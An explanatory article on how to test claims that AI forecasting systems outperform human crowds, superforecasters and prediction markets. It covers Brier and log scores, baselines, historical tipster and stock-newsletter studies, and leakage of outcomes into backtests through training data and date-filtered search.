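# Testing claims that AI forecasting systems beat human crowds and markets

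## What does it mean for an AI to out-forecast people or a market?

An AI forecasting system is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure around it, that gives probabilities for future events. Since 2024 researchers and companies have claimed that the best of these systems match or beat human forecasters, but they use different comparisons, so a system can satisfy one claim and fail another. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a system that came close to the combined forecast of a crowd. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) reported no statistical difference between twelve pooled models and a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. By July 2026 models were being compared with elite forecasters, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely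 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In November the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and some traders say their systems have made fortunes on betting markets.

### Questions, crowds and prices

A forecasting question needs an outcome that people can agree on afterwards. For example, in spring 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file a first registration statement for a public share offering before 15 March. Forecasters give a probability while the question is open. Once the outcome is known, the site resolves the question as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then scores the forecasts.

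A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts on one question into a single probability, often by taking the median. Metaculus's Community Prediction, for example, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A crowd forecast is usually more accurate than most of its contributors, because their errors partly cancel and someone is always updating their forecast.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. News moves the price quickly. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives the example of a contract on whether the AI model Grok 4 would be released before the end of 2025. The market odds jumped to 95–99% when Elon Musk announced in late June that the release was days away.

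Some people forecast much better than others, and they aren't always the people you'd expect. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war. Forecasting tournaments later gave researchers a way to score people on stated probabilities. A superforecaster is someone selected for a record of very accurate forecasts in such tournaments. Metaculus also selects and pays a group of elite forecasters, called Pro forecasters, based on their past records.

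### From a question to a number

The simplest AI forecasting systems are little more than one prompt. Metaculus runs dozens of them to compare models. Each model receives the question, some background, the resolution rules, a summary of recent news and today's date. It must then write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No, one that ends in Yes, and finally its forecast as a percentage.

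More elaborate systems put the model inside a scaffold, a program that makes it search, reason in steps and combine several forecasts. In the system that Alur and colleagues built, several copies of a model research the question separately. Each copy chooses its next search based on what it has just read, and ends with a probability. Single runs are erratic (one misses a key article, another uses the wrong historical frequency), so the system needs to combine them. When the researchers had a model read all the forecasts and pick a final number, it did worse than a plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results with a supervisor model that looks for points of disagreement and runs further searches to settle them.

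Language models tend to give forecasts too close to 0.5, and may answer 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.85. To correct this, Alur and colleagues apply a formula called Platt scaling, which in practice pushes forecasts away from 0.5. A simple version squares the odds, so 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 0.69 (odds of 9 to 4), and 0.9 becomes 0.99.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, describes a trial in which Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three could share a mistake, and nobody can score the forecasts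 until 2040.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. Suppose an AI gives an event a probability of 0.8, the market price is 0.6, and the event happens. The AI scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the market scores 0.16, so the AI looks four times as good. If the event had not happened, the AI would have scored 0.64 and the market 0.36.

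That single result says almost nothing about who is the better forecaster. Imagine that the true chance was 0.6, so that the market was exactly right and the AI overconfident. The AI still wins the comparison 60% of the time. Its fault only shows in the average. If the true chance is *q*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *p* is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term, here 0.24, is luck that no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero for the market and 0.04 for the AI. On ten independent questions like this one, the AI would still score better than the market about one time in six. Even with the AI wrong by twenty percentage points every time, it takes roughly a hundred questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. It takes far more if the gap is smaller or if the outcomes are correlated, for example because they all depend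 on one election.

This happens to real forecasters too. In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster describes a dozen questions on which each of their forecasts was closer to the outcome than the crowd's. On many of them, the forecaster had said about 20% and the crowd 40%, and none of those events happened. The forecaster attributed this partly to luck.

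The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Here higher is better and 0 is perfect. In the example above, the AI scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 and the market ln 0.6 = −0.51. The two measures differ most at the extremes. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens, but if it doesn't, the score drops from −4.6 to −6.9, so one extremely confident mistake can outweigh many good forecasts.

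Metaculus bases its rankings on the logarithmic score. A forecaster's peer score on a question is the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If the AI and the market were the only two entrants, the AI would get +29 when the event happens and −69 when it doesn't.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Some plausible rules are not proper. If the score were the probability given to the correct outcome, a person asked whether a fair die will land on six would do better on average by answering 5% than by answering the true probability of about 17%.

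Calibration is a separate quality. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of about 30% happen, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is desirable, but it is easy to achieve without knowing much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, since one in five of the 10% forecasts came true, but clearly knows more. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

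### What the forecast has to beat

The unavoidable term *q*(1 − *q*) depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so a score on its own means very little. The term is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Anyone who knows the 5% frequency can score 0.0475 without reading any news. A percentage of correct answers has the same weakness. As Alexander points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

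Comparisons across studies often involve questions of different difficulty. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compares a score of 0.135 for OpenAI's o3 model with a human crowd's 0.149 from one earlier study and a human score of 0.121 from another, but warns that the question sets differ in difficulty, which should carry more weight than the scores. A usable test compares the system with a baseline, the forecast it must beat, made on the same questions at the same time.

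"Superhuman" can mean at least six things, depending on the baseline. The table shows invented results for one AI system with a Brier score of 0.120 on 200 questions.

| Claim | Baseline's result on the same questions | Does the AI system pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the average person | 0.190 | Yes |
| Better than the median of a public crowd | 0.145 | Yes |
| Better than the best individual forecasters | 0.115 | No |
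| Better than a team of those forecasters | 0.105 | No |
| Better than the market price | 0.125 | Yes |
| Able to profit from trading against that price | Fees exceed the gains | No |

The maker of this system could truthfully announce that it beats both the crowd and the market, even though it loses to good human forecasters and can't make money. The rows aren't ranked by difficulty, since a market with few traders may be easier to beat than a handful of experts.

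Something similar happens with real systems. On questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark described below, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108 and the median of a group of superforecasters scored 0.111, a difference too small to show which was better. In the same report, on a different set of questions from busier prediction markets, the system did worse than the market price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111. Someone could therefore call the system expert-level or say it loses to the market, depending on which result they quote.

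The human baselines also need care, because "the crowd" can mean different things. On the ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues found that the median of the public's forecasts scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159. Rankings also depend on who else took part. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own studies, reports that one of the site's simple bots came 33rd against 1,130 humans in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is about the top 3%. But most of those people answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, which put it in the lower half.

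A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it was unfair to compare a single AI with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether an AI can replace one expert. It is weaker if an organisation could hire the whole group, or if the AI system itself pools several forecasts, as many do.

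Timing matters most when comparing an AI's forecast with a market price. An AI that forecasts on Friday has an unfair advantage over Monday's price, because it may have read four more days of news. An AI can also match the market by looking up the price and repeating it. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that ambitious benchmarks measure a system's edge over the human crowd, not just whether it matches the crowd.

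Accuracy and profit are separate tests, and a system can pass either one while failing the other. A system that is slightly more accurate than the market price may still make no profit if its advantage is smaller than the cost of trading. A system that is less accurate than the price can also make money. Suppose the price is 0.5 on each of ten questions, the AI says 0.9 every time, and six of the events happen. The AI's Brier score is 0.33, clearly worse than the market's 0.25. Yet ten contracts at 50 cents cost $5 and pay out $6. The bets make money because the AI was right that the price was too low, and its large overestimate doesn't reduce the profit because every bet is the same size.

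"Parity", the word in many recent headlines, is a weaker claim than it sounds. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that it usually means the AI and the humans are statistically indistinguishable. They may be equally good, or the test may have had too few questions to tell them apart. The comparison by Schoenegger and colleagues used 31 questions, which may well be too few.

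### Backtests and live tests

Researchers can run any of these comparisons in two ways. In a backtest, they take events whose outcomes are already known, try to restrict the system to information from before a chosen date, and score its forecasts. Halawi and colleagues ran a backtest on questions published after their models' training data ended. Developers depend on backtests because they take hours instead of months and can cover thousands of questions. Their weakness is time leakage, which happens when information from after the forecast date reaches the system.

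A live test records forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers can't leak to the system. This makes it the first evidence to look for when judging a claim about beating humans. Live tests are slow, though, and other researchers can't repeat them exactly because the web that the system searched has since changed. They also don't protect against luck, a weak baseline or a system that copies the crowd.

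Two live programmes supply much of the evidence on AI forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of them, ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. It releases new questions every two weeks, some from prediction markets and forecasting sites and others generated from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. It compares AI systems with the median forecasts of superforecasters and of the general public. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes the current scoring as a Brier-based index, adjusted for difficulty, on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

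In Metaculus' FutureEval programme, outside developers enter bots in seasonal tournaments, and Metaculus ranks the major AI models on a fixed prompt. Each season, a team of Pro forecasters answers about a hundred of the same questions as the bots, with its forecasts hidden from them, and Metaculus compares the team with the bots by peer score.

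## How did researchers test tipsters against betting and stock markets?

In the early 1930s the American economist Alfred Cowles compared the advice of Wall Street's forecasters with the stock market's returns. Later researchers ran the same kind of test on tipsters, people who publish predictions of sporting events for others to bet on. Sport suits this work well because, as Stekler, Sendor and Verlander point out in *Issues in Sports Forecasting* (2009), a survey of the research, a match has a definite result at a known time and betting markets supply a huge number of observations.

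These studies tested three things that are easy to confuse: whether a forecaster was more accurate than the market price, whether the forecasts added information that the price lacked, and whether someone who followed the forecasts could have earned a return. A tipster who is less accurate than the price may still know something the price doesn't reflect.

### Turning odds into probabilities

Bookmakers quote odds, so researchers first have to convert them. Decimal odds give the total payout for each $1 staked, including the stake, and 1 divided by the odds gives a raw probability. Suppose a bookmaker offers these odds on a football match:

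| Result | Decimal odds | 1 ÷ odds | Probability without the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.00 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Draw | 3.40 | 0.294 | 0.278 |
| Away win | 3.80 | 0.263 | 0.249 |
| Total | | 1.057 | 1.000 |

The raw figures add up to more than 1 because the bookmaker pays slightly less than fair odds. The excess, here 5.7%, is the bookmaker's margin. Someone who wanted $100 back whatever the result would have to stake about $105.70. To remove the margin, researchers usually divide each raw figure by the total, which gives the last column.

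A test that skips this step makes the market look less accurate than it is, because every one of its probabilities is too high. But dividing by the total can also leave errors, since it assumes that the margin falls evenly on all outcomes. In American horse racing, people bet too little on favourites and too much on outsiders, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Where this bias occurs, the converted odds overstate the outsiders' chances, and a forecaster who knows nothing about horses could beat them by slightly lowering every outsider's probability. Stekler and colleagues note that the bias doesn't appear in Hong Kong or Japan.

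The margin also means that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money. In the example, the market's estimate for the home side is 47.3%, but a bet at 2.00 breaks even only if the home side wins half the time. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 49% would lose, on average, 2 cents on every dollar bet.

### Are tipsters more accurate than the price?

Figlewski's *Subjective Information and Market Efficiency in a Betting Market*, first published in 1979, compared professional handicappers' published forecasts of horse races with the odds at the track, which come from the public's bets. According to Stekler and colleagues, the handicappers picked the winner 28.7% of the time, while the favourite, the horse with the shortest odds, won 29.4% of the time. Both methods did better than choosing horses at random.

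Forrest and Simmons (2000) studied newspaper tipsters who predicted English football matches. Graham Kendall, summarising their result, writes that tipsters can often beat random selection but do worse than someone who picks the home team every time. Random picks among a home win, a draw and an away win are right a third of the time, while always choosing the home team is right about 46% of the time, according to long-run frequencies quoted by Stekler and colleagues. A tipster whose hit rate falls between those figures can look skilled while knowing less about the teams than the league table shows. Hit rates are a little unfair to tipsters who deliberately pick outsiders at long odds, though, because such picks can lose most of the time and still make money.

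The importance of the baseline is even clearer in American football. In a study summarised by Stekler and colleagues, Song and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 forecasts by 70 experts, mostly sports commentators, for the 2000 and 2001 professional seasons. The experts and the statistical systems each picked the winner about 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the betting market.

Most bets on American football are on the point spread, the margin by which the favourite has to win for a bet on it to pay. Against the spread, the experts were right 50% of the time. Bettors had to stake $11 to win $10, so they needed to be right 52.4% of the time to break even. The commentators' 62% came from real knowledge about which team was stronger, but the spread already reflected that knowledge.

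Bookmakers are also experts, and they have money at stake. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odds-setters as forecasters*, compared published odds on nearly 10,000 English football matches with a statistical model that used many measurable facts about the teams. The model failed to outperform the bookmakers, which surprised people in the field because studies had usually found that a good statistical model beats expert judgement. The odds also became more accurate over the five years of data, as growing competition made careless pricing more expensive.

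Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, compared prediction markets, bookmakers' odds and tipsters over three seasons of Germany's top football league, using between 678 and 837 games depending on the comparison. Prediction markets and bookmakers' odds were equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than the tipsters.

### Can a less accurate forecaster still add something?

A local reporter might judge football poorly but learn early when a goalkeeper is injured. The reporter's forecasts would be less accurate than the odds on average, but a bettor would still want to read them. To look for this kind of value, researchers combine the forecasts with the price, often in a regression, and check whether the combination predicts results better than the price alone.

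Figlewski found that the handicappers' forecasts contained considerable information, but the track odds already reflected nearly all of it, presumably because many bettors read their columns. Bettors at the racecourse took full account of the handicappers' views, while those who bet through New York's off-track system didn't, so how much a forecast adds to the odds depends on who else is setting them.

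The value of newspaper tipsters is more disputed. Stekler and colleagues conclude from Forrest and Simmons's work, among other studies, that such tips have little value. Brown and Reade (2018), in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds*, read the same study as showing that the tips did poorly compared with the betting market but improved its forecasts when combined with them. Both can be right, since a small improvement in forecasts may not help a bettor. Amor and Griffiths (2003), in *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters*, repeated the test with five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne, comparing them mainly with a statistical model instead of odds. Most of the five passed simple tests of performance, but this did not mean they used public information well, and only two seemed to have relevant information of their own.

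Spann and Skiera found a larger gain. By Brown and Reade's account, the betting market alone named the correct result in 53.69% of the German games, and the market combined with the pooled tips did so in 56.52%. A hit rate measured on 700 or 800 games has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the gain is encouraging but not decisive. The state-owned bookmaker charged fees of 25%, and betting on the combined forecasts lost 9.08%. Spann and Skiera calculate that with fees of about 12%, or none, bettors could have profited systematically by following the prediction market and betting only on selected games. Lower fees would not have changed the forecasts, so the loss reflects German betting fees more than the quality of the forecasting.

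Statistical models have also added information that prices lacked. Stekler and colleagues describe a horse racing model based on the characteristics of horses and jockeys. The final odds explained more of the results than the model did, but combining the two worked better than using either alone. They also list several football studies in which models contained information missing from the bookmakers' odds, which is not fully consistent with the result from Forrest and colleagues. In college basketball, two studies found statistical rankings more accurate than the betting market at picking tournament winners. These were the only such exceptions in the survey, and one of them covered a single year's tournament.

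### A crowd of amateurs that did beat the odds

The best evidence in favour of tipsters comes from amateurs. Brown and Reade studied Oddsportal, a website that compares bookmakers' prices and lets its users post tips. The site ranks users by the return their tips would have earned, but awards no prizes. The researchers chose 4,995 users at random, because choosing from the top of the rankings would have made tipsters look better than they are. They collected every tip those users made between January 2012 and January 2017, about 1.79 million.

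To keep the observations independent, they looked only at the first listed outcome of each bet, such as a home win, which left 310,127 bets. They took the average odds across bookmakers as the price. At a given price, an outcome was 1.6 percentage points more likely to happen if most of the tipsters had backed it than if they hadn't. The returns were as follows:

| Bets placed | Number of bets | Average return |
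|---|---|---|
| Every bet | 310,127 | −2.28% |
| A majority of tipsters backed the outcome | 142,875 | 0.01% |
| The same, with at least two tips | 68,339 | 1.32% |
| A majority of the more experienced tipsters, at least two tips | 74,013 | 0.82% |
| A majority of the tipsters with better past returns, at least two tips | 74,028 | 1.12% |

The 1.32% profit is small but unlikely to be luck, because the spread of returns that Brown and Reade report implies a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points. Their figures also imply that following the tipster on events with only one tip lost about 1.2%. The difference suggests that the value comes from agreement between tipsters, although some of it may come from the events, since popular matches attract more tips.

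Picking out the better tipsters didn't help, which is odd because superforecasters selected on past results do well. The likely reason is that a betting record is a very noisy measure of skill. The average user in the sample had made about 360 tips, and returns vary so much that a record of that length has a standard error of roughly five percentage points. A user showing a 5% profit may therefore have no skill.

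To explain how unpaid amateurs could know something that bookmakers don't, Brown and Reade suggest that a contest with rankings rewards people for relying on what they alone know, because repeating the common view can't take anyone to the top. Each person's forecasts then become more erratic, but the errors partly cancel when the forecasts are averaged. People in a market have less reason to set aside what everyone already knows. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. Users could also see earlier tips and may have copied them, which would make the crowd less useful.

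The gain in accuracy behind this profit was tiny. Brown and Reade fitted their formulas on the first half of the period and tested them on the second half. Prices alone had a Brier score of 0.20506, and prices combined with the tips scored 0.20500. The improvement was statistically significant only because the sample of bets was enormous. In the football example above, leaving the bookmaker's margin in the home-win probability would add about 0.0007 to the expected score, more than ten times the improvement from the tips, so a careless conversion of odds can easily create or hide an edge of this size.

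### Opening and closing prices

Betting prices usually move between the market's opening and the start of the event, and the last price before the start is called the closing price. In *The Economics of Wagering Markets*, a survey of the research, Sauer (1998) concludes that well-informed bettors drive these movements and that the movements improve prediction.

In American professional basketball, for instance, bookmakers set an opening line early on the day of the game. Stekler and colleagues report Gandar and colleagues' finding that the closing line predicted the winning margin better, but add that the improvement was too small to matter economically. Little news about the teams was likely to emerge in those few hours, so most of the improvement probably came from bettors correcting the bookmakers. In Australian horse racing, too, *A Case Study on the Informational Efficiency of Markets*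 (1998) found that odds at the start of the race predicted winners better than earlier information did, and that a consensus of opinions was more accurate than individual ones.

The closing price is therefore a harder baseline than the opening price. It can reflect all the information behind the opening price, plus later news and the bets of everyone who thought the opening price was wrong. A tipster who beats the opening price may only have spotted mistakes that other bettors were about to correct. To beat the closing price, a tipster has to know something that the price still didn't reflect when betting stopped.

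Requiring every forecast to beat the closing price would be too strict. A tip published at noon can't take account of an injury announced at six, so the noon price is a fairer test of what the tipster knew. Beating the closing price anyway is impressive, but losing to it doesn't prove a lack of skill. Closing prices also have faults. *Market efficiency and the Greek fixed odds betting market* reports that the opening odds on football contained information that the closing odds hadn't fully absorbed.

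Many of the older football studies had no moving odds to compare tipsters against. Stekler and colleagues explain that football bookmakers traditionally set their odds at the beginning of the week and didn't change them. A tipster writing on Friday was therefore competing against odds that were several days old.

The result of a test also depends on whose price the researchers use. The University of Reading's *Information prices and efficiency in an online betting market* covers 51 online bookmakers and more than 16,000 English matches since 2010. The odds were broadly unbiased, but individual bookmakers didn't make full use of the information in their competitors' odds. A forecaster may therefore be able to beat one bookmaker just by using the others' odds.

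### Could a follower have got that price?

A tip's value to a follower depends on the price the follower can still get. Suppose a tipster recommends a team at decimal odds of 2.10, and the team's true chance of winning is 50%. A bet at those odds has an expected profit of 5%. If the odds have fallen to 1.90 by the time a subscriber reads the tip, the same bet has an expected loss of 5%. The tipster can honestly report a profitable record based on odds of 2.10 while subscribers lose money. A popular tip may itself cause the odds to fall, as followers rush to bet on it.

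Bettors may also be unable to use the highest advertised odds. Brown and Reade used average odds partly because Oddsportal's archive didn't keep the best ones, and they treat their 1.32% as a lower bound because a real bettor would look for better odds. But they also point out that a bookmaker offering unusually generous odds may refuse large stakes, or cancel a bet if the odds were clearly a mistake. In a thesis on football betting, Oikonomidis found that some bookmakers were slow to adjust their odds to new information, but judged that bettors probably couldn't exploit this because those bookmakers were very likely to restrict successful customers.

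The 1.32% figure may be too low for someone who always finds the best price, but it may be too high for a follower who has to wait for enough tips to know what the majority thinks, because the odds may have moved by then. To settle this, researchers would need a record of bets actually placed, with the stakes that the bookmakers accepted.

Even real profits can vanish quickly. Stekler and colleagues describe statistical models of American football that would have picked profitable bets 59% of the time in 1983 but 39% of the time in 1984.

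### Stock-market advisers

Shares have no final result that pays 1 or 0, so researchers compare an adviser's return with that of a suitable alternative. Cowles (1933) used the market averages. According to ETF Trends (2013), this meant tracking more than 7,500 recommendations and transactions over four and a half years and collecting share prices and dividends by hand.

Novel Investor's *Seeking the Elusive Market Oracle* quotes the results, which were poor. Twenty fire insurance companies, which invested their own money, did 1.20% a year worse than shares in general between 1928 and 1931. From January 1928 to June 1932, twenty-four publications that tried to predict the direction of the whole market did 4% a year worse than the average of random forecasts.

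With 24 forecasters, the best record will look good even if nobody has any skill. If each one has an even chance of beating the market in any year, one or two of the 24 will probably beat it four years running. Cowles therefore generated 24 random records to see how good the luckiest would be. According to The Irrelevant Investor, the best real records fell within the range of the random ones, while the worst forecasters lost more than chance would explain.

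Cowles's test of the editorials of William Peter Hamilton, a famous Wall Street forecaster, seemed to show that Hamilton couldn't predict the market, but the test had a weakness. Brown, Goetzmann and Kumar (1998) re-examined the evidence in *The Dow Theory* and found that Hamilton's advice had earned positive risk-adjusted returns between 1902 and 1929. The adjustment matters because an investor who sometimes moves out of shares takes less risk than one who always holds them, and should expect a lower return in a rising market. Dimand and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, note that the market analyst Robert Rhea had published a similar objection in 1933. They add that by 1944 Cowles accepted that one unnamed forecaster had a long record of success that chance couldn't explain.

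Later studies of investment newsletters compared the advice with a more closely matched alternative. According to CXO Advisory, a research service for investors, Graham and Harvey studied 15,172 recommendations that 237 newsletters made between 1980 and 1992. These newsletters told readers how to divide their money between shares and cash, so Graham and Harvey compared each one with a matching mix of cash and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Fewer than 35% of the newsletters beat that mix.

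A less careful baseline can make tipsters appear to beat the market. *The Performance of Investment Newsletters* (Jaffe and Mahoney, 1998) studied newsletters that recommended individual shares. CXO Advisory reports that the newsletters' picks returned 1.32% a month between 1980 and 1996, before trading costs, against 1.26% for the S&P 500. But the newsletters tended to favour smaller, faster-growing companies, and their picks showed no advantage over shares in companies of similar size and valuation.

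*Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (Metrick, 1998) used the most complete records, covering every recommendation by 153 newsletters over 17 years, including newsletters that had since closed. The transaction dates let Metrick compare each recommended share with a suitable benchmark day by day. The newsletters' average advantage was close to zero. Some had excellent records, but no more of them than chance would produce, and the best record was no better than chance would produce among 153 newsletters. Buying what past winners recommended earned no extra return. But another analysis, which Martin Sewell summarises, found that following newsletters with a good previous ten months beat the market by 2.56% a year after adjusting for risk.

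Some people beat the stock market, and the clearest cases involve private information. *Performance Evaluation in Financial Economics* (Metrick, 2002) describes a study by Metrick, Jeng and Zeckhauser of trades that company directors and senior managers made in their own firms' shares between 1975 and 1996. The shares they bought beat the market by 10.2% a year, and a substantial advantage remained after adjustment for risk. The shares they sold showed no unusual returns. About a quarter of the adjusted gain on purchases came within five days of the trade, and half within a month. Insiders reported their trades monthly, so an outsider who waited for the report could easily have missed much of the profit.

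Metrick also warns against reading too much into the many findings of "no significant advantage". Even with a portfolio of 100 shares and ten years of data, the standard error is typically about 3% a year. An adviser with a true advantage over the market of 5% a year, a remarkable achievement, could therefore easily fail a standard statistical test. Baks, Metrick and Wachter asked how much faith in skill an investor would need before putting any money with an active fund manager. Given the funds' records, believing that one manager in 10,000 had skill worth 3% a year was enough. Ordinary statistical tests can't distinguish that belief from the belief that no manager has any skill.

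## Could the AI have seen the answer before it forecast?

In a backtest, a language model forecasts events that have already happened, so the outcomes may be in its training data or on a web page that it reads. Even a little of this time leakage can distort its score.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how much. They treat a leak as something that pulls a forecast part of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. If the leak covers a share *w* of that distance, the Brier score becomes

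(1 − *w*)² × the honest Brier score

If an honest forecast is 0.6 and the event happens, the score is 0.16. A vague memory of the answer that moves the forecast halfway to it, to 0.8, cuts the score to 0.04, which is three quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. Leaks matter most when the outcome was a surprise, because an honest forecaster would have scored badly on those questions. If 2% of the questions in a backtest leak, the result may hardly change, or the wrong forecaster may come first.

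### Training data

Researchers usually try to avoid memorised answers by testing a model only on questions that resolved after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its developer says the training data ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model saw no later data. For example, the date may describe only the main phase of training, while the human feedback used to refine the model was collected later.

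Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, it didn't identify a meeting. When they told it before asking that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that the example isn't conclusive, because the press was already discussing the visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. Companies can also leak information through the standing instructions they give a chatbot. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

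Asking the model what it knows is no safer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. To measure knowledge, it left out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so guessing would score about 27%. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. Of the facts it said it didn't know, it got 61% right. Keeping only the questions whose answers GPT-5 claimed not to know would still leave a badly contaminated test.

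Stated cutoffs can also be too late. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing for events after mid-2021, more than two years before its stated cutoff. That error is harmless for a backtest, but it's another reason not to treat the published date as a measurement of where a model's knowledge ends.

A model's release date is a much more reliable limit on what it could have seen than its stated training cutoff, provided the developer doesn't change the model afterwards. Paleka and colleagues suggest using the release date, or at least leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. But this leaves the newest models with the fewest usable questions, and a comparison of several models needs questions too recent for any of them to have seen the answers.

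### Search results written or edited later

Most serious forecasting systems also search the web. In a backtest, researchers typically rely on the search engine's date filter to return only pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the date limit to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded every page for information from after the limit.

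| Share of questions with at least one page that… | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contains major leakage | 71% | 81% |
| directly reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

The grades are approximate because the model's grades exactly matched those of human graders on only 76% of a sample of 134 pages, although most of its errors were small.

The pages leaked later information in several ways. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database first published in 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with nothing recent in its text but a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the dates on pages isn't enough. A page can also reveal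 an answer by what it leaves out. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, one result was a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025 that listed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how such pages affect a score by giving the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.108 with pages that contained strong leaks, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.244 with no pages. The leak-free pages therefore barely improved its score in this test.

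That gap overstates how much leaks distort an average backtest, because the researchers picked the 93 questions for which a search had turned up the answer. The model also received the leaky pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally come with them. Very roughly, if 41% of questions leaked this badly and the others not at all, the average score would improve by 0.055, which is still larger than most of the disputed gaps between AI systems and crowds. Recent questions are safer, since people have had less time to edit the pages. About 46% of the pages that Google returned for 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

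Deleting every contaminated page wouldn't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine still chooses and ranks the older pages that remain. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a December 2018 cutoff and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a 2024 announcement discussed below, gives a more worrying example. If Israel attacks Iran, earlier articles that predicted an attack may rise in the rankings while those that argued against it fall. Even if a model reads only old articles, their selection can still reveal the answer.

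### Questions that give the answer away

Backtests need questions with known outcomes, and that requirement can reveal the outcome. One question in Halawi and colleagues' 2024 dataset asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024. This question could not resolve No until 2036, so the answer had to be Yes.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset, by Tao and colleagues, was similarly trivial. The pattern can also favour No. If a question asks whether Queen Elizabeth II lived to 100 and had resolved by 2025, the answer must be No, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. A model can only reason like this if it detects that it is in a backtest, but a developer who tunes a system on such questions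 may build in the bias without noticing. Researchers can prevent this by keeping only questions whose answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, whichever way they resolved.

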